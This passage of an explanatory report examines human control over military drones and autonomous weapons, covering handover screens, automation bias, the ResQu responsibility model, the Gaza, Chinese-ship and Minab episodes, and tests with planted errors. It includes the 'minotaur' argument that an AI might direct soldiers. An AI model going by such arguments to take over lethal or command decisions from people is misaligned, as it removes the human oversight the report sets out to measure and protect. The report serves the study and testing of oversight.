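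But automating a task changes the job left for people. An officer who no longer tracks rockets has to watch a computer track them, and people are bad at watching a screen where nothing happens. The lists also treat strengths as fixed, although machines keep improving.

Another approach, which includes Sharkey's five levels of control, ranks systems by how much the machine does. This makes systems easy to compare, but it gives a single number to a machine that does many jobs. The drone can fly itself and still need a person to identify every vehicle, and its level doesn't specify what the person needs to see.

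Later researchers concentrated on how people and machines depend on each other. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. Observability means users can see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability means they can easily redirect it when they see a need to.

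Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from how people work together and found four requirements:

- The members agree to work together, and warn the others before dropping out.
- They can predict one another's actions.
- They can redirect one another as conditions change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share, and repair it when it breaks down.

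They saw an example of the last requirement in an army exercise. The brigade commander called a staff member to check that they had noticed an important event on a shared display, because the display did not show who had seen what.

Most of their ten challenges for machines concern communication. A machine should signal when it is failing, make its plans and limits obvious, interpret people's signals, and direct their attention without overwhelming them. It should also work with people to adjust goals and plans, and limit the time and effort that coordination takes.

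In 2004 Klein and colleagues thought no foreseeable machine could fully meet these demands, and that future ones might at best resemble a young child or a novice. Today's language models interpret instructions far better than that comparison suggests. But Klein and colleagues also warned that machines become harder to predict when they adapt to their operators, and more capable software may worsen that problem.

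Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, turned interdependence into a design method in 2011, which they called coactive design. Designers take each task in turn and ask who can do it, who could help, and what each side must be able to see, predict or change. For the drone, part of the answer might look like this:

| Task | Drone | Operator | What the design must provide |
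|---|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the search area | Reliable while navigation works | Can spot a large error on a map | A map with the drone's position and the area's edge |
| Find vehicles | Good in tested conditions | Good, but tires | A way for the operator to mark vehicles the drone missed |
| Judge who is near a vehicle | Poor | Often good, with a clear picture | Camera control, and enough fuel to circle |
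| Stop the attack | Always able to | Able to only with a link | A rule for stopping without an order |

The third row would change the aircraft itself by requiring a movable camera and more fuel, which an approval button added at the end could not provide.

Drake and colleagues (2022) used coactive design at the US Naval Postgraduate School to study a crewed aircraft that launches a drone on reconnaissance missions. They produced requirements and simulations but did not build an aircraft. Such work may also save money. In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) point to US Defense Department investments in autonomy that raised operating costs instead of lowering them. They argue that machines built without attention to teamwork can require more people and training.

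### Giving people all the moral decisions

Coactive design helps engineers divide tasks but does not determine which ones a person must keep. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) proposes the rule that only people make moral decisions.

They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical safety, privacy or freedom. Deciding not to act and passing the decision to somebody else both count. People must also have enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make these decisions. A self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in dangerous traffic fails this condition. The driver may then be blamed for a bad design, a result known as a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

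Machines may still carry out moral decisions that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship a crew chose as the target. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship, and even less clear for an uncrewed vessel ordered to attack anything it classifies as a threat. Each leaves more interpretation to the software than the one before. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp line between carrying out a decision and making one.

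The rule's main weakness is that almost everything a drone does could count as a moral decision. Even its choice of route determines whose gardens its camera records. Designers therefore have to judge which choices matter enough to reserve for people. The rule is still useful because it makes them list those choices and defend each one they leave to software.

van Diggelen and colleagues advise people to settle as much as possible beforehand and to use control during the operation for late adjustments. They describe several reusable ways of dividing the work, which they call team design patterns. The names and most of the weak points below are additions.

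| Pattern | How it divides the work | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Joint work | The machine estimates risks and compares options, and a person decides. | The person may simply accept the advice. |
| Takeover | The machine does routine work while a person watches, and the person takes over when a moral question arises. | The person has to notice the question. |
| Advance decision | One or more people settle the moral questions in planning, and the machine follows their instructions. | They may not foresee the situation. |
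| Advance decision and final check | People decide in planning, and someone decides again just before the action. | The final check needs time and usually a link. |
| Machine referral | The machine recognises a moral question and passes it to a person. | The machine may not recognise it. |
| Artificial moral agent | The machine decides, using a model of human values. | It conflicts with the rule, unless its decisions count as human because people supplied the values. |

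For a surveillance drone, an advance decision might ban flying low over civilians. Under the takeover pattern, an operator who saw civilians would choose its altitude at that moment.

Some systems should work alone only in certain surroundings. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that fires autonomously only in open water, against fast incoming missiles. If a system's use would be unacceptable in all surroundings, this restriction amounts to a ban.

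Machine referral is attractive because nobody has to watch the machine all the time. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, describe a version for robots that search burning buildings. The robot would use features such as the number of victims and the risk of collapse to recognise a morally sensitive situation, then pass the decision to an operator and explain the circumstances. The operator could also step in without being asked.

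The dangerous case is a sensitive situation that the robot treats as routine and the operator overlooks. If the robot misses ten out of 100 sensitive situations and the operator catches half of those, five get past both. But if smoke hides a victim from the robot's camera, it also hides the victim from an operator watching the same picture, and nearly all ten might get past. The study collected five experts' views on how to measure human control over such a robot, and did not test the robot.

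### What soldiers and nurses said

van Diggelen and colleagues tried out part of their approach with eight soldiers. They imagined a dog-shaped robot with the abilities they expected in about eight years, and left it unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry did not plan to arm such robots. In the scenario, an explosion has damaged a block of flats, and teams of three soldiers and five robots search for victims and suspects. The soldiers walked through this on a treadmill in virtual reality, and a week later they discussed which values mattered in the mission.

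Several people said that human control was important but should not add to their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's actions. They felt less in control when the robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. They also had trouble telling whether a robot was friendly. One said that care should always come before speed.

These are good reasons to show operators where each robot is and what it is doing. But the exercise had no comparison group and did not commit to any of the patterns, so it is not evidence that one pattern works better than another.

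van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, did try three patterns, with experienced ambulance nurses. The nurses and a software agent decided which patients in a simulated pandemic would get intensive care, a hospital bed or treatment at home. They felt in control when the consequences appeared quickly. When the consequences came much later, they felt less in control and less responsible, which is a warning about leaving moral decisions to the planning stage. They also made little use of the software's explanations during the task, though afterwards they called them useful.

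### A handover after an alarm

Those findings affect how a drone should pass a decision to its operator. Suppose the drone near the town is following a vehicle that its recogniser labels a military truck. The vehicle stops beside a house, and a monitor raises an alarm. The drone holds fire and starts circling before it contacts anyone. The operator's screen could then show the following, in this order:

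1. What the drone is doing and what it will do next: it is holding fire and circling, and will return in six minutes unless it receives another order.
2. The reason for the alarm: the vehicle has stopped ten metres from a house.
3. The live picture, without the recogniser's label.
4. What has changed: the last minute of video, which may show somebody getting out.
5. What the drone cannot detect: the far side of the vehicle is out of view, and the picture is four seconds old.
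6. The label and score, if the operator asks for them.

The first two items take a few seconds to read and show the operator how much time there is to think. The label comes last so that operators form their own view before they see the machine's. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman similarly require that a robot's explanations not bias the person who decides. Showing the label last slows the operator down when the label is right. This order would be a poor fit for the ship's officer, who has about ten seconds to understand the display and needs everything at once. Testers should compare this order with others.

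From the same screen, the operator should be able to move the camera, keep the drone circling while fuel lasts, rule out the vehicle or the whole street, recall the drone, or pass the decision to somebody with a better view. Approving the attack should take a separate, deliberate step, and the approval should lapse if the vehicle moves or anyone approaches it. The operator should not be able to widen the search area or switch off the monitor from this screen, because the commander sets those limits and an operator in a hurry should not be the one to loosen them.

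The handover ends when the drone displays the order it has received and the operator confirms it. Soldiers do the same by radio with phrases like "roger that". In the fictional evacuation that Hepworth and colleagues describe, the robot vehicle repeats its route and limits to the commander before it leaves. If Hawley's account of the Hornet shootdown is right, a message that the launchers would fire automatically once ready might have exposed the misunderstanding in time.

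Handovers also go wrong when they come too late. Klein and colleagues describe autopilots that compensate for ice on a wing without any sign to the crew. When the autopilot reaches its limit, the pilots suddenly have to control an aircraft they thought was flying normally. The usual remedy is an alarm with a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say that in practice it tends to trigger too early or too late. Showing the trend as well would help. If the drone must stop when its score falls below 0.90, the operator should be able to see the score slipping from 0.97 to 0.93.

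The number of machines each operator supervises also matters. In the earlier time budget, the drone's operator needed 50 seconds for each alert. Suppose one operator supervises eight drones, and each raises an alert at random about once every 20 minutes. While the operator handles one alert, there is about a 25 per cent chance that another drone will raise one. The screen should therefore show which of the waiting drones will run out of fuel first.

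### Interfaces and training

Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, studied these needs for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), partly by interviewing eight experts. An interface has to support three stages of awareness: noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Puscas reports that a badly designed display on the USS Vincennes gave the crew the impression that the Iranian airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing.

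The American directive calls for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Puscas warns against treating this as a demand for simple screens. Many specialists think that a simple display of a complex system only hides the complexity, so the operator first encounters it when something fails.

A good display also cannot keep an operator alert through hours of watching. A British defence ministry report suggests having operators search for particular objects or investigate anomalies. An expert told Puscas that the real answer is to give people meaningful tasks. The drone operator could choose which stretch of road to search next, and would then already know the road when an alarm came.

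The more reliable a system is, the less closely people watch it and the less practice they get at taking over, so they are unprepared when it occasionally fails. Puscas also cites research on cars that found that levels between partial and high automation are particularly unsafe, because drivers crash when they think the car is handling more than it is. A weapon with several modes should therefore display the current one prominently.

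Training has to teach operators where the system is weak as well as how to use it. One expert told Puscas that engineers tend to highlight what their system does best and find it hard to be open about its weaknesses. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, since the crew can't tell when to overrule it.

An operator who has learned when one version of the software fails may be wrong about when the next one will, so crews need new training after a significant update.

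### Trust that matches reliability

Calibrated trust means trusting a machine as much as its reliability in the current situation justifies. Suppose the drone's recogniser is right 98 per cent of the time by day and 70 per cent at dusk. If nine in ten pictures are taken by day and the rest at dusk, it is right about 95 per cent of the time overall. An operator who knows only the overall figure will expect about five errors in every 100 pictures taken at dusk, when there will actually be about 30.

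The screen could instead show how often the system was right in similar conditions, such as "right in 70 of 100 test pictures at dusk". Van der Waa and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation because it takes little effort to read. For an unfamiliar scene, the screen should show that no test results apply, because any percentage would encourage trust that no test supports.

Reliability at one task is also weak evidence of reliability at another. Wood (2026) points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system might find and hit enemy vehicles reliably without ever checking for civilians nearby. A system that often holds fire may be less reliable at striking but better at avoiding harm. Operators therefore need to know how far to trust a system for each task.

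Wood thinks trust comes more from familiarity than from explanations. Tank commanders sometimes sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. This is a good argument for letting crews practise often with the machine they will use. But Wood concedes that pet owners who know their animals well do not always predict their behaviour correctly, and a confident crew could be just as wrong. Training should therefore include failures, so that crews can compare their expectations with what the machine does.

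### Military practice in 2025 and 2026

Armed forces have adopted the language of teaming more quickly than its methods. Bode describes Project Convergence, a US Army effort that experiments with formations of soldiers, robots and AI and includes exercises with Australian and British forces. Its aims include shifting risk from soldiers to machines and giving soldiers more information. Bode criticises such programmes for assuming, much as the old lists did, that people remain in charge and that human and machine strengths simply add up.

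The best-known air projects pair crewed aircraft with uncrewed ones such as Australia's Ghost Bat. The Ukrainian swarms are closer to routine combat use. Whether a swarm and its operator form a team, as Klein and colleagues define it, depends on what the operator can see and change after marking the area.

There is little evidence that such arrangements keep people in control. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* reports that researchers usually run experiments in simulations, some as simple as a flat grid, and have used most of these test environments only once or twice. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on defence research, calls meaningful human control a requirement that is "not yet a validated interface". Its target for testing override and abort controls with real operators under realistic conditions is 2029 to 2030, by which time some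 armed forces will have used these machines in combat for years.

### Objections to the word "teammate"

A machine cannot be punished, feel guilt or answer to a court, so calling it a teammate may mislead people about who is responsible. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaboration assumes partners of similar status, and that respect for human dignity may require a sharp distinction between real and false peers. States at the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that policy should not treat autonomous weapons as if they were human.

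Puscas replies that engineers use "teaming" as a metaphor for close dependence and do not mean that machines share legal responsibility. That is probably true of most engineers, but soldiers may take the metaphor more literally. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Soldiers may grow attached to robots whatever anyone calls them, but that is not a good reason to encourage the attachment.

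Wood would call the person a handler, as with a military dog. A dog may act unpredictably, but its handler decides when to let it off the leash and answers for the result. The term makes responsibility clearer than "teammate" does. Wood acknowledges that the comparison fails in one important way, because a software fault, unlike a frightened dog's mistake, can affect every drone that runs the same program. No single handler could prevent that, so the developers and the officials who approved the software must answer for it too.

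Teamwork may also spread decisions so widely that nobody is answerable. Bode argues that in practice people and machines share agency, the capacity to choose and act, because software shapes which options a person sees. An officer who approves a target may be choosing from a list that depends on other people's data, labels and settings. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's use, and they would rely on the military unit's controls as a whole. But in a long chain, each person can shift responsibility to the next. It is safer for designers to name who answers for each choice, including the choice of training data and alarm thresholds.

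Critics also suspect that "teaming" is a friendlier name for more autonomy. The definition partly supports this suspicion, since it requires the machine to act independently. Hepworth and colleagues openly want people to move from control to command, and find it paradoxical to build autonomous machines and then limit their autonomy to satisfy a demand for control. In a report, SIPRI and the Red Cross instead interpret the term as a sign that militaries want people to keep control.

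Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, doubt that people will lead these teams. They expect more minotaurs, in which AI directs human bodies, than the centaurs supporters often picture, in which a human head directs a machine's body. They expect this because software has advanced faster at planning than robots have at moving through mud or handling objects. In Amazon's warehouses, software already directs people to the items they must collect. Sparrow and Henschke add that an AI commander might prevent some friendly fire and keep more soldiers alive, which could make it ethically preferable.

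That is a serious argument for letting software plan routes or warn that friendly troops are nearby. It is a weaker argument for letting software decide to attack, because a warning that makes soldiers stop would prevent friendly fire without giving software the power to order fire. The minotaur also shows that a "team" can divide power in almost any way, so the word alone does not guarantee human control.

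### The principle without the word

Most of the principle still applies if designers stop calling people and machines a "team". The handover from the drone works the same way whether its operator thinks of it as a colleague, a dog or a tool. People still need to see what the machine is doing, predict what it will do next and redirect it in time. The machine has to signal trouble before it reaches its limits, and crews have to practise with the version they will use.

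Designers can restate the more human parts of teamwork as engineering requirements. Instead of agreeing to warn the others before dropping out, the drone must send a signal before it loses a function. The commander's written limits replace the shared goal, and a record of tests in the conditions the drone is operating in replaces trust. The only thing lost is the suggestion that the machine has obligations to anyone. Designers would still have to record who receives each handover, what that person can see and change, and who is accountable for the outcome.

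## Testing whether the person at the decision point really decides

A drone's log might record that an operator received a handover, watched the picture for 30 seconds and approved the attack. The log would look the same if the operator had been approving every request that day without thinking. To tell the difference, testers have to find out what the operator does when the drone is wrong.

### How approval becomes a formality

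Lack of time is the most obvious cause. An operator with five seconds can check perhaps one thing, such as whether the picture shows a vehicle. Too many alerts have the same effect, because each gets only a few seconds of attention.

More time doesn't help an operator who has no independent information. If the screen shows only a box labelled "truck" and a score of 0.97, the operator has nothing to check the label against.

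Rare errors are a subtler problem. If a recogniser is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and an operator reviews 100 a day, the operator will encounter an error about once every ten days, and could approve everything unseen and still be right 99.9 per cent of the time. GZERO Media (2026) relays the journalist Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of such software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why it had flagged each target. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 specialists, mostly from civilian fields, similarly reports that as AI agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and gradually give up decisions they never meant to hand over.

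Officers may also face pressure to approve targets. They may have to justify a refusal to a commander who wants more strikes, but they rarely have to justify an approval unless something goes wrong.

Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output unchecked, accounts for only part of this. Researchers divide the resulting errors into commission, following wrong advice, and omission, failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. An operator who has no time to check the output, or nothing to check it against, may make the same errors without any bias, and vigilance training won't help.

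### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

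They did so 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to a little knowledge making people overconfident in AI.

But the curve describes who listens to AI, which is not quite the same as who follows it when it is wrong, and changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

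The most relevant military study since then, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), measures errors directly. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did the same task. The study compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. It counts errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. After adjustment for differences such as age, background in AI and practice scores, the cadets followed the AI in 8.3 per cent of rounds when it was wrong, and the other group did so in 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

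The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, but the description made almost no difference to the other group. The cadets' response is a good reason to tell operators how thoroughly a system has been tested.

Kahn and colleagues suspect that West Point's training explains the difference but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right against the comparison group's 52 per cent. The adjustment allows for this, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. In addition, the comparison group took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common.

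Rejecting good advice, known as algorithm aversion, can also kill. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they say, overrode the Aegis system's correct identification of the Iranian airliner. They report that both groups in the experiment rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, which is close to the number of all their easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524), so it seems to include rounds in which cadets already had the right answer and didn't need to change it. For the same reason, wrong advice probably overturned somewhat more than 8.3 per cent of the cadets' correct answers.

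These results are hard to apply to weapons mainly because the advice was wrong about half the time, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems. A cadet who follows 8 per cent of wrong advice when errors are this frequent might follow far more of it after a month without an error. The experiment also lasted only about 12 minutes and did not test errors of omission.

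### People with AI compared with AI alone

Neither experiment measured whether the person and the AI together did better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on that question and others. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining them helped when the person alone outperformed the AI, and hurt when the AI alone outperformed the person.

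Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI would outscore about 70 per cent of people without it. But they scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, but the agreement with the earlier analysis is reassuring because the two share almost no studies.

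Results varied greatly between experiments. Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments might explain this correlation.

Fewer than one in ten of the update's 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. A weapon test that also left out the machine working alone would probably make the operator's role look more useful than it is, because an operator who merely copies a good machine will beat an operator without one. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure of an overseer. An operator who wrongly refuses to attack a few military trucks but stops one attack on a school bus may be well worth having, so testers should count wrongful attacks separately.

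### The ResQu model

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a numerical measure of how much of an outcome is due to the person using the machine. The measure depends on how well someone who knows the machine's output could predict the outcome. If they could predict it perfectly, the person using the machine has contributed nothing.

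The model measures unpredictability as entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy is:

> H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The person's share of responsibility is:

> Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the machine's output. The share is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known, divided by the uncertainty before it was known.

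Suppose a machine recommends attacking 100 of 200 vehicles and sparing the other 100, and the operator follows 99 recommendations of each kind. The operator attacks 100 vehicles and spares 100, so the uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z), is 1 bit. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome 99 times in 100. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01), or 0.08 bits, so the operator's share is 8 per cent.

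| How often the operator follows the machine | Uncertainty left | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 0% |
| 99 times in 100 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.47 | 47% |
| Half the time, by tossing a coin | 1 | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness in the score, which measures influence but not judgement. An operator who tosses a coin gets a perfect score because the machine's output no longer predicts the decision, while one who studies all 200 vehicles and correctly agrees with the machine each time gets zero. A low score is therefore a reason to test the operator with some wrong recommendations before drawing a conclusion.

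Douer and Meyer use the model mainly to compare designs. They assume an ideal operator who knows how good the machine is and sees different evidence, such as a camera picture when the machine uses another kind of sensor. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. These figures are the same whether the operator is in the loop or on the loop, because the model ignores time. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

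They found an exception when the operator and the machine's designers set very different thresholds for attacking, perhaps because the operator considers a wrongful attack much worse. The operator's share can then rise from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, even if the machine is three times as good.

### Gaza, the Chinese ship and Minab

Several disputed accounts from recent wars describe people approving what software suggested. The systems helped people choose targets or assess intelligence. None was an autonomous weapon, and a person formally made each decision.

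The best-known dispute is about Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported on a system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One officer described spending about twenty seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts the outlet's claims that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time.

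The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, also think the reports of decisions made within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

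Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and what they looked at, would settle much of this. If the twenty-second check happened as the officer described, it was too narrow as well as too fast, because confirming that a target is male will not reveal that the software has marked the wrong man.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN story of 18 September 2026 based on accounts from four people familiar with the episode. During the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in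 the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that all four sources were anonymous. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN. The claim that the episode "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. If the account is accurate, the officials caught the error because they could check the original material. Another reader might well have passed the finished report, since it looked like any other. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always left out how uncertain their sources were, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

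On the first day of the Iran war, in February 2026, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children killed, while Keating puts the toll at more than 150 people, mostly children. According to an NPR transcript in Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role*, a preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause.

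AI's role in the strike remains unconfirmed. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, to sift intelligence and flag possible targets. Lyngaas reported that it was unclear whether AI had contributed to the error and that the Pentagon was investigating. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. That may be true, but it leaves open what those people had seen. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school and that it is unclear whether anyone had started an optional vetting process.

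Critics often point to the pace of the strikes. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed a sworn statement by a Pentagon official that US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about 21 an hour. If an independent check takes one analyst two hours, 42 analysts working around the clock could keep up, and planners can check fixed buildings before a war starts. The pace alone doesn't prove that the checks were perfunctory. Keating reports that Palantir has since changed the software to review its underlying intelligence again before it makes a recommendation. That should help, but reviewing the same database won't correct an entry that still lists a school as a barracks.

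### A test with planted errors

A simulator test can show whether the operator really decides. Testers collect realistic recordings, let the machine label them, and add cases in which they know the machine's recommendation is wrong. The operators know that such cases exist but not when they will appear. Airport security does much the same by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. For a weapon system, testers should plant errors only in a simulator or on a console that cannot release a weapon.

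The planted errors should cover each way that fixed rules fail, from a broken transmitter to an attempt to surrender. Some should be visible in the live picture, and others only in material that the operator has to open, such as a map note that marks a school. In some cases the machine should raise no alarm, since operators must also catch problems it fails to flag.

Testers then compare the person alone, the machine alone, and both together on the same kinds of cases. The table gives invented results for 1,000 vehicles, 100 protected and 900 military. When the two work together, the person can reject the machine's recommendations but cannot add targets.

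| Arrangement | Protected vehicles approved (of 100) | Military vehicles refused (of 900) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 15 | 90 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 30 |
| Both together | 8 | 60 |

Although the combination approves the fewest protected vehicles, the operators stopped only two of the machine's ten wrongful recommendations. If a similar group of operators refused seven of those ten vehicles when shown them without the machine's label, then the label caused the first group to miss five errors they would probably have caught. That difference is a direct measure of automation bias. A better display, perhaps one that shows the label last, might help operators catch some of those errors.

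Testers should repeat the comparison with different review times, with one drone and with several, and at the start and end of a shift. If operators catch 85 per cent of planted errors when given three minutes but 40 per cent when given ten seconds, the weapon's operating limits should include a minimum review time. In some sessions, a senior officer could ask for faster approvals to test whether the catch rate falls.

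Once a weapon is in service, its logs should record each recommendation, the operator's response, the time taken, the evidence the operator opened and the reason for any override. Someone has to check later whether the overrides were right, because a high override rate can mean careful operators or a bad machine. Crews should also report near misses, ideally to a shared repository like the one the US Senate committee proposed.

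### How many trials are enough

A test in which operators catch all 50 planted errors is weak evidence for a manufacturer's claim that they miss at most one in 100. Operators who really miss one in 50 would still catch all 50 more than a third of the time.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a claimed rate with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough trials for that chance to be no more than 0.05:

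> n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p when p is small

The shortcut works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to about 4.7/p, or roughly 470 for a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100. Testers must set the number of trials beforehand, or they could keep going until the results happen to look good.

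When a test measures how well operators catch errors, only the planted errors count as trials. If one recommendation in 50 is a planted error, operators have to review about 15,000 recommendations to see 299 errors. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 125 hours. At a more realistic rate of one in 1,000, it takes about 2,500 hours. Most testers will therefore plant errors far more often than they occur in use, which keeps the operators unusually alert. Running the test at two or three different rates would show whether the catch rate drops as errors become rarer.

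The trials also need to be independent. If one operator catches all 299 errors, the result is evidence only about that operator. Similarly, testing 299 versions of the same ambulance provides little evidence about how operators handle anything else. Tests with many operators and scenes are better, but they need more trials than the formula gives, because each person tends to repeat the same mistakes. The tests need to be repeated after any significant software update.

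Testers can run far fewer trials by measuring the machine and the operator separately. Suppose the machine wrongly recommends an attack once in 200 cases and operators miss one in ten of those errors. Together they would wrongly attack once in 2,000 cases. Supporting that figure by testing them together takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. Testing them separately takes about 600 failure-free trials for the machine and 30 for the operator, using planted errors. This method is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the machine's real ones, because whatever caused a real error may also mislead the operator. Testers should therefore include as many of the machine's real errors as they can find.

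### Results that should block approval

Directive 3000.09 sets no minimum catch rate, so the approving officials have to choose one, and they should do it before they see the results. Whatever figure they choose, several results ought to stop them from approving a weapon on the grounds that a person controls its attacks:

- Operators refuse wrong recommendations no more often than right ones. Their refusals are then no better than chance.
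- Operators catch clearly fewer errors with the machine's label than without it.
- Everything the operators can see comes from the machine's own selection or interpretation of the evidence.
- The catch rate falls below the minimum at the shortest review time or the heaviest workload that commanders plan to use.
- Operators miss nearly every case of one serious kind, such as surrender, even if their overall rate is good.
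- The test had too few trials to support the claimed failure rate.

Under these conditions, officials could not claim that the operator of the rocket-defence gun controls each shot, since no operator can do much in two or three seconds. They could still approve the gun as an autonomous weapon, with strict limits on its targets, its hours of use and the airspace around it, and they should then judge it on how well those limits work.

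The drone near the town has no such alternative, because its operators are the main protection for the people on the road. If they fail the test, commanders should not use the drone there until the operators have more time, better evidence or fewer drones to watch, and have passed the test under the new conditions.
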